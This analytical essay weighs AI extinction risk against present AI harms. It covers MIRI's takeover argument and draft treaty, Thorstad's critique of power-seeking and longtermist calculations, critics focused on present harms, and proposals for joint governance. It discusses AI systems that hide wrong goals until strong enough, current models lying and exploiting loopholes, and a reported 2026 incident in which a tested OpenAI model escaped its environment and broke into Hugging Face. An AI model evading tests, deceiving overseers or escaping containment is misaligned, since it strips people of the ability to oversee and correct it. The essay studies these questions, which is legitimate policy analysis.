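Someone who wants governments to watch extinction risk might be satisfied with an official who has the power to halt a single project. Others think governments should put the risk ahead of other concerns, even if that requires great sacrifices. Two arguments lead to this view. One is that AI will probably kill everyone if development continues on its present course. The other is that extinction would prevent all future generations from living, so even a small reduction in the risk outweighs almost any other good. A person can accept either argument without the other, because a likely extinction is reason enough to act for the sake of people now alive, and even a low risk is reason enough if future generations matter as much as some philosophers think.

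### Extinction as the default outcome

*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI is likely to cause human extinction. MIRI is a US nonprofit that has spent two decades on the technical problem of directing very capable AI. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Their reasoning has four steps.

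The case begins with the argument that AI will not stop at human ability. In about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, because computer hardware runs much faster than neurons, developers can always add more of it, and AI systems can help design their successors.

MIRI next argues that superintelligent systems will pursue goals persistently. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. Anyone who wants an AI system to finish long projects in an unpredictable world needs it to be similarly flexible and persistent. MIRI doesn't claim that such a system would have feelings or humanlike desires.

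MIRI then argues that these goals will be wrong. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals directly, and a system can score well without having the goals they intended. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was useful until they invented junk food. Tests may not reveal the problem, since a system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act on them.

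Finally, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people without malice. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more energy, matter and control. People use up resources and could build a rival system, which would give the superintelligence a reason to kill them. They might also die as a side effect if fast-growing machine industry gave off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable.

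For the total to reach 90%, each step has to be nearly certain. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of 41%, and at 50% each the total is about 6%. MIRI would answer that many different goals and plans lead to the same result, so its argument doesn't depend on one particular scenario. That answer supports the last step well, but it gives less support to the claim that training will fail to instil concern for people. Still, a reader could seriously doubt every step and be left with a risk that no government should ignore.

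### What a halt would require

MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It wants governments to start by creating an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced work to monitored sites and deciding who would give the order to stop. These steps would prepare governments to stop the whole field, but they would be putting extinction risk first only if they actually stopped it.

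In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid new models on a scale that companies have already passed. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

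The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After four years, a developer could do with $10^{24}$ operations what had once taken 81 times as many, so a cap on computation alone would no longer be effective. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could escalate further. The halt might last for decades.

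Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, industry and financial markets would bear losses, the United States would give up its technological lead, and the world would forgo useful AI. They add that inspections could leak secrets and that a government could abuse its new surveillance powers. They concede that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

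They defend these costs without relying on MIRI's 90%. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, they write, and societies already pay for strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison shows that a 10% risk would justify great expense, but a government must also consider how much of the risk the treaty would remove. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A treaty that drove the work into secret laboratories could leave the world no safer. But if the 10% is right, even a treaty with a one-in-five chance of working would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points, an enormous benefit.

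### Whether AI systems would seek power

The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, disputes the argument that an AI system's goals would lead it to overthrow humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as money or staying in operation. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

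Thorstad agrees that training can produce slightly wrong goals. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too highly, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. The argument for extinction risk requires a system that gives so little weight to avoiding human disempowerment that some other goal outweighs it. Known failures are much milder, and many come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, it refused on the ground that its aim would be to save lives.

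MIRI's essay replies to this kind of evidence by arguing that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values. The exchange shows that GPT-4o could produce the right answer, but not how a much more capable system would act if it had real power. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. But if good behaviour is no evidence of safety, the 90% estimate has to rest mostly on the theory that Thorstad disputes.

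Some researchers have tried to give the theory a mathematical basis. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves a system with no further options, so most assignments favour avoiding it. In a toy version, a system can end in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. There are six ways to assign a high, a medium and a low reward to the three states, and in four of them the high reward goes to a state other than shutdown.

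Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also reverses the count by replacing the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Most assignments of reward then favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If a clever system would recognise the trick, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Training also doesn't choose rewards at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to rob her.

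The objection is convincing against the theorem but less so against MIRI, whose main claim is that developers don't know how to give an AI system the equivalent of a decent upbringing. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need only imperfect moral learning to see that disempowering humanity is wrong, but a system could see this and still not act on it. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which doesn't show that AI is safe. Still, his objection makes 90% look far too confident and weakens the case for a halt lasting decades, since he is right that policies on this scale need correspondingly strong arguments.

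### Bostrom's rule and Ord's case

The argument from future generations could hold even if Thorstad were right about power-seeking, because it doesn't depend on extinction being likely. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would destroy the whole of the future.

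Bostrom puts a number on the loss. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there is room for $10^{16}$ future lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or 100 million. He calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers, which would raise the total to at least $10^{52}$ lives.

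From this he derives a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids extinction and every other existential catastrophe. In an earlier paper, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he wrote that for some utilitarians reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". By 2013 he was describing maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he acknowledged other moral ends.

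Toby Ord, another philosopher, made a related case in his book *The Precipice* (2020). According to Thorstad's papers, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with only about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes such as asteroids and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He attributed much of the rest to engineered diseases and misaligned AI. He argues that humanity has gained power faster than wisdom, but could have a very long future if it gets through the present danger. He complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. Part of the reason is that every country benefits from prevention no matter which one pays, so each would rather leave the bill to another.

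On Bostrom's figures, a government should accept almost any economic cost to reduce the risk of extinction. Fifty years is one 20-millionth of a billion years, so a fifty-year halt to AI would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than 0.000005 percentage points, even if those fifty years were otherwise worth nothing. Bostrom's practical advice is much milder. He suggests that the most cost-effective step at present may be to fund analysis of the risks and possible ways to reduce them. The ranking is extreme, but it may require little more than continuing attention until someone finds measures that work.

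Even people who care about the far future as much as Bostrom does can reject his rule, Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Against Maxipok* that the rule assumes the future will be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, with little in between. In their example, a world government would cut extinction risk from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control that makes all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, although that choice loses about five times as much value as it saves. A treaty that gives states sweeping powers over computing would need the same comparison of value lost and value saved.

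### Later risks and smaller populations

Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's arithmetic is that people who survive one danger still have to survive the next. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value $v$, and every century carries the same risk of extinction $r$. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is $v/r$. Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by $f \times r$, so its value is

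$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v.$$

Halving a 20% extinction risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to protect. No government action on this century's risk can be worth more than one extra century of human life. That cap is still very high, but it is far below the value of a billion years. A policy that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

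Making later centuries more valuable helps less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, then at a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. The way to get an astronomical value back is to suppose that the danger is temporary. These are *High risk, low reward*'s figures for a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century and then drops:

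| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries of value | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the danger lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have. Thorstad finds no good reason to expect that humanity faces a short period of danger followed by great safety. He argues that hopes for growing wisdom lack detail, and that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but do little against a hostile superintelligence.

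In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the point to Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. That figure is calculated as if one action could secure the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay at around 2 in a million in every century, about 100,000 times lower than 20%.

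Thorstad also re-examines a published estimate for a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he includes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

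The future may also hold far fewer people than Bostrom assumes. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection of only 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would then save about 300 lives rather than 100 million. Thorstad accepts that such long projections could be wrong, but he doubts the usual reasons for expecting fertility to recover. He notes that it is falling even in the groups that have the most children, and that labour-saving inventions such as washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. He leaves out minds that run on computers, whose numbers might change in very different ways.

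### A danger that comes only once

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the assumption that risk stays constant. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but superintelligence may be more like a danger that people face once and either survive or don't. It may also turn out to be impossible to build. A benign superintelligence might even remove the other dangers for good. This last possibility matters most for AI, but Thorstad doesn't answer it. He mentions it in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* and sets it aside as too difficult to treat in the space of a paper.

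The reply also argues that uncertainty about the risk raises the expected chance of a long future. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which leaves less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true figure was at least ten times lower. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

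This is a good objection to any model with a single fixed risk, but it doesn't fully restore Bostrom's conclusion. The reply suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement". At 5%, if success brought the most favourable result in the table, worth 160 centuries, the policy would gain 8 centuries of expected value. If success meant a risk of only 1 in 10 million per century, the gain would be about 8,000 centuries. Whether extinction risk takes priority over everything else would depend on the chance of success and the risk that remained afterwards, and nobody knows how to measure either.

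This reply is also in some tension with a long halt. If it takes a benign superintelligence to end the danger, every decade of delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered disease for that much longer. MIRI can answer that it wants to delay superintelligence only until people can build it safely, but MIRI expects this to take a long time.

### If both arguments fail

Even if Thorstad is right that nobody has shown extinction to be likely and that the far future adds little, the threshold for monitoring in the previous section doesn't change, because it counted only the 8 billion people now alive. Thorstad allows that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to living people alone, and says that his arguments do little to challenge those measures.

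His criticism of the power-seeking argument should lower a government's estimate of the risk, but not to zero. Bostrom observes that when an analysis finds a tiny risk, most of the danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an expert panel puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the panel has made a serious mistake and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the panel's figure.

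A monitoring office could also investigate this dispute. Thorstad expects training on a wide range of material to make dangerous misgeneralisation less likely as systems improve, while MIRI expects behaviour to improve without a reliable change in the underlying goals. The office could check whether more capable models still pick up unintended goals, and whether they behave differently when they see no sign of being tested. MIRI would not accept good results as proof of safety, but bad results would be strong evidence against Thorstad's view.

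Some of the preparation for a halt would remain worthwhile too. A government need not believe extinction is likely to keep a list of large data centres and decide who has the authority to close one. MIRI notes that an off switch would help in lesser emergencies, such as AI systems stuck in a loop that clogs the internet. The ban on large training runs and the restrictions on research would need another justification, because they would cost a great deal even if the danger turned out not to exist.

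## The case for putting present harms first

Officials who spend time on a danger that may never arrive have less time for people whom AI systems are already harming. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial and social bias in AI, has long argued that those people should come first. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Many researchers and writers share her priorities for different reasons, and they disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

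### Harms with a record

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Gebru and three co-authors answered within days in a statement for her institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products, synthetic media were reproducing prejudice and polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

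The simplest reason for starting with present harms is that nobody has to predict them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the present risks "real and here now". A regulator can interview the victims, inspect the system and count how often it fails. The Noema essay adds that researchers have already published rigorous studies of such harms and proposed remedies, whereas the unknowns increase the further ahead anyone forecasts. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that provoked Price's essay similarly contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks".

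*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement, makes a separate argument that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. At the time, the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. Lazar and colleagues argue that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut their data centres and handed everything to governments. Because those leaders had not done so, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signatories expected the danger only after a scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

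The inference was reasonable in 2023, but it fits the industry less well now. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Keeping data centres open is also weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe, because they may think a competitor would take their place if they closed them.

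Lazar and colleagues make a better argument in passing when they ask why anyone would trust governments to handle the risks of future AI if those governments won't do the hard work on the risks they already face. If a government has never made an AI company disclose how it trained a model or pay for damage the model caused, it would be trying to do both for the first time in an emergency.

### The people affected

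The harms on these lists fall unevenly. DAIR's statement mentions immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. Its signatories want these people to have a say in what companies build, rather than leaving the decision to technology executives or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money.

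Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, bases an argument about justice on this unevenness. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI systems already threaten or shape the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that waiting to act until a threat would also kill the most privileged person in the world, as extinction would, implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until they reach that person. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the DAIR statement with Gebru, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

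Extinction would kill the poor along with the rich, so concern for people with little power can't be a reason to ignore it. Whittaker objects to making them wait. This objection is strongest when a public body has done the harm, for instance by using a faulty system to refuse somebody a benefit. That person has a claim against the government, and a stranger's worry about the 2030s does not cancel it. The claim is a reason to put redress first when staff are short, but a few people could still study extinction risk.

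### The Hugging Face breach

Gebru also wants to shift attention from an AI system to its builders when the system does damage. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon. When a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly rather than analysing the bridge's ethics, and they can ask because builders need permits. According to the DAIR statement, accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

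In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) applies this reasoning to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing a model in a supposedly sealed environment when the model got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many news reports said the model had "gone rogue", but Ball prefers the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account. The test ran without the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and the engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Mitchell concludes that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place".

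A regulator who accepts that account can deal with the breach much as a building inspector deals with a collapse. Extinction risk offers far less to work with:

| Step | The breach | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hugging Face, which can complain and list its losses | Everyone, but nobody has suffered the harm yet |
| Evidence | Records of the test and of what the model did | Tests of current models, and arguments about later ones |
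| Responsible party | OpenAI, which built the model and ran the test | Unknown, and perhaps a company that doesn't exist yet |
| Remedy | Close the route, keep the safeguards on, supervise the test, pay for the damage | Security rules, limits on development, the power to halt a project |
| Check on the remedy | Testers try to get out of the repaired environment | Partial checks only, such as drills and tests of how models behave |

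The last row matters most for the critics' case. If testers escape again, the regulator knows the repair failed and can order another. But if humanity survives the next twenty years under strict limits on AI, nobody will know whether the limits worked or the danger was never there.

The breach is an imperfect example of what Gebru and Whittaker have in mind. It illustrates responsibility and remedy but not the injustice, because its victim was a technology company with its own lawyers and engineers. Someone wrongly refused a loan might not know that an AI system had made the decision, and would find it much harder to gather the evidence in the middle column.

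The incident also bears on extinction risk, though Ball tries to keep the two apart. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could wipe out humanity, he pointed to this same breach. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" He is right that a break-in at a data platform is a very long way from the death of everyone. But unlike a bridge, the model could search for a way around its constraints, and it found and used an exit its makers had overlooked. That is worth knowing, whoever was at fault. Mitchell says the operators could have switched the model off at any time, had they been paying attention. They weren't, so her account is also a good argument for requiring someone to monitor such models.

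### Industry influence over the rules

Ball also objects to the language used to describe the affair. An independent report commissioned by OpenAI described the AI agents as running "workstreams" with "coordinators" and "recruiters". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich, whom he quotes, noticed that the report never described the company as the investigator in charge, with norms of conduct to follow. Readers of such a report learn much about what the agents did but may forget to ask who set them running.

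Gebru thinks companies benefit from this on a larger scale. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI of marketing faulty and unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. The *Nature* editors suggested in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

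Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, explain why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. The company's profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI kills everyone. Neither outcome costs the company anything this year, whereas a ruling on discrimination or working conditions could. They also trace how money reaches policymakers. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that the access changed any law.

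The argument about profits works well against voluntary safety research and self-policing, but badly against the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because few executives would invent a danger to have their own largest training runs banned. One of the four people who wrote the *Noema* essay is a vice president at Google, so if working in the industry discredits warnings about extinction, it should also discredit the essay's reassurance.

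Price advises ignoring attacks on the motives of people who warn of a danger, unless those motives bear on whether the warning is credible. A company can profit from saying something true. But that answers only the charge that the warnings are false, and much of the critics' concern is about who gets to write the rules. Ball doesn't think Coxon or Hubinger is insincere. In his later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that the real counter-argument to the industry's claims is about their framing rather than the probabilities. He accuses the technology companies of cultivating a myth of men so clever that outsiders cannot judge what they make. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, has a more practical worry. She says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that the debate about slowing down is also about who gets to dictate it, and that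 a few large companies are claiming the right to set the pace for everyone else.

Governments could reduce this influence by employing people who can check what companies tell them. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports Gebru's complaint that when a company announces a mathematical breakthrough, politicians read its press release instead of asking expert mathematicians, then draft poor laws in a hurry. A public office with its own experts would help politicians check such claims, whether they are boasts or warnings. It could also monitor extinction risk without relying on what the industry says.

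### Denying the risk and ranking it lower

Some of these critics do more than rank extinction risk below present harms. The DAIR statement calls the "powerful digital minds" of the pause letter imaginary and asks people to direct their concern elsewhere. Anyone who agrees has no reason to fund even a small monitoring office. Hooker also says extinction isn't a credible risk, and worries instead about misinformation and AI agents with access to people's bank accounts. The *Nature* editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, which, taken literally, rules out any public attention to it.

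A critic needs more than doubt to justify ignoring extinction risk altogether. Hooker recalls that Sam Altman once thought GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release, and that it now seems quaint. That is a fair reason to discount his next warning, but one false alarm about a weaker system cannot show that the chance of extinction is below one in a million. People can also draw opposite lessons from the same news. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, took that summer's reports as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

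Ball dismisses "apocalyptic fantasies" and wants urgent laws against present dangers such as fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse images and deepfakes that subvert elections. But he also complains that no one seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his 10%. Finding that out would be part of a monitoring office's job.

The remaining critics object only to giving extinction risk priority. Lazar and colleagues write that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it", and endorse the precautionary principle and concrete steps against harms that have not yet occurred. They expect a "rogue human" using AI to do serious damage well before any rogue AI could. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter, but objects to making superintelligence the sole focus. The *Noema* essay says that research on existential risk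 should continue, in part because work on detecting manipulation by AI systems would be useful now.

*Noema*'s case against prioritising extinction risk rests on the limited capacity of governments. Legislatures can pass only so many laws a year, and regulators can concentrate on only some risks. The extent to which attention to one risk displaces attention to another is an empirical question, but rules written with extinction in mind can also do direct damage. A ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias and for small companies to compete with large ones. A monitoring programme imposes no such ban. The essay compares extinction risk from AI to the risk from asteroids, on which societies spend relatively little because other problems are more pressing, although they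 still pay astronomers to look for them.

### Certainty and expected loss

People who worry about extinction usually reply that how certain a harm is does not determine how large it is. If a faulty medical system is sure to kill 1,000 people and another danger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion, the expected loss from the second is 80 times as large. Calling present harms "real" and extinction "hypothetical" describes the evidence for each, but a government still has to compare what it would lose.

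*Noema* answers that this reasoning repeats Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Like Pascal's mugging, the wager lets a vast enough loss override every other concern. The essay argues that people who accepted the wager for AI would want to outlaw advanced computer chips and bomb data centres, which most AI researchers do not want. The objection weakens arguments that rely on boundless numbers of future people, but not the calculation above, which includes only people now alive and would favour the medical system if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. The remaining dispute is about how small the chance is and whether anyone can estimate it.

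The critics can also argue that regulators can check whether a remedy for a present harm works, which they can't do for extinction. Suppose a harm has three possible remedies, and only one, nobody knows which, works. A regulator who can measure the results tries a new remedy each year until one succeeds. On average, the right one is in place for nine of the first ten years. A regulator who can't measure the results has to choose once, with a one-in-three chance of being right, and so gets an average of 3.3 good years. Being able to check makes the effort 2.7 times as effective, or 5.5 times with ten possible remedies. That is a solid reason to put present harms first when the expected losses are close, but it can't offset an expected loss 80 times as large unless none of the remedies for extinction would work.

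AlgorithmWatch's answer is more radical because it rejects expected-loss calculations. Loi and colleagues argue that these calculations give most weight to whatever is easiest to count, and leave out dignity and justice only because they are hard to count. On a rights-based view, a government can't make up for violating one person's basic rights by benefiting other people. They add that present harms could also lead to collapse, because human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this path about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but admit that their claim of bias against such long causal chains needs empirical research.

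People have rights that a calculation of expected harm leaves out. No court would dismiss a claim for wrongful arrest because the money for damages could slightly reduce the risk of extinction. But the people a future AI system might kill also have a right to life, and governments don't wait until every discrimination claim has been heard before they build flood defences. The sensible way to respect both sets of rights is to set a minimum for enforcement and redress that no forecast can reduce, and to compare risks when spending the rest. That minimum must be limited, because a ministry that had to end all discrimination by AI systems before working on extinction risk would never start. AlgorithmWatch does not ask for that. It wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", and deciding where to put them requires research.

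## The case for governing present and future risks together

Some researchers think extinction risk and present harms compete less for staff and money than people who put either one first assume. A government pays for measures such as inspections and security rules, and one measure may reduce several risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry can afford one of three programmes. The first averts 4 units of present harm, the second averts 4 units of expected loss from extinction, and the third averts 3 units of each. A ministry that begins by deciding which risk matters more will choose the first or the second, although the third averts 6 units in all.

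Supporters of governing present and future risks together hold that a single ranking of risks is a poor guide to what a government should fund. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby urges governments to address both kinds of risk instead of arguing that limited resources force a choice. This view depends on there being programmes that address both. But a ministry that can pay for only one more inspector still has to decide what the inspector will look at, so it needs to know where the two concerns overlap.

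### What the two camps disagree about

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" blur several distinctions, and that dividing researchers into two camps makes them misread each other. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI would come soon. The real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

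The division also leaves out questions about the long-term effects of current systems, which fit neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and how present uses of personal data might change what people expect to keep private. They place most of their own research in this gap.

Better labels won't remove the disagreement, however. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of it comes from a tension between working on the most extreme problems and the best understood ones. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, identify two further differences. Researchers in the "alignment" camp think people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while those in the "ethics" camp think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. The alignment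 camp also tends to focus on benefiting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives more weight to people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues nevertheless find that both camps support many of the same policies.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose a way to act while the dispute continues. They borrow a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a practical decision without settling why it is right. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could support without sharing a theory of where rights come from.

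They suggest four areas where such agreements might work: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from manipulation and surveillance. One person may worry about companies that profit from watching their customers, and another about a future regime that uses AI to impose its values forever, but both could vote for the same limits on surveillance.

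Stix and Maas also use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues. They helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature. A few selected cases can't establish that unity caused these outcomes, since the superpowers had their own reasons to sign a treaty.

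Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose, which doesn't require shared reasons, may break down when circumstances change. For example, one group might support limits on AI weapons because the weapons kill civilians, and another because they could start a war too fast for anyone to stop it. A weapon that was more accurate but also faster would divide the two groups. An early agreement may also cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. They think the worst outcome is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute without requiring anyone to act. They recommend tying agreements to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

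Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want to make the disagreement easier to discuss. They note that companies routinely manage very different risks at once. An energy-intensive chemical producer can guard against spills this year while preparing for its whole way of operating to stop being viable. Sætra and Danaher tentatively place AI risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, with extinction from runaway AI rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias rated extremely likely but lower in impact. They then apply two principles from risk management, that effort should be proportionate to the risk and that the responses to different risks should fit together.

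The grid allows a risk manager to recognise a danger and tolerate it for now. A government that did this with extinction risk could still pay people to monitor it. The grid clarifies the old dispute but doesn't settle it, because it doesn't show how much attention a rare and enormous danger deserves compared with a common and smaller one.

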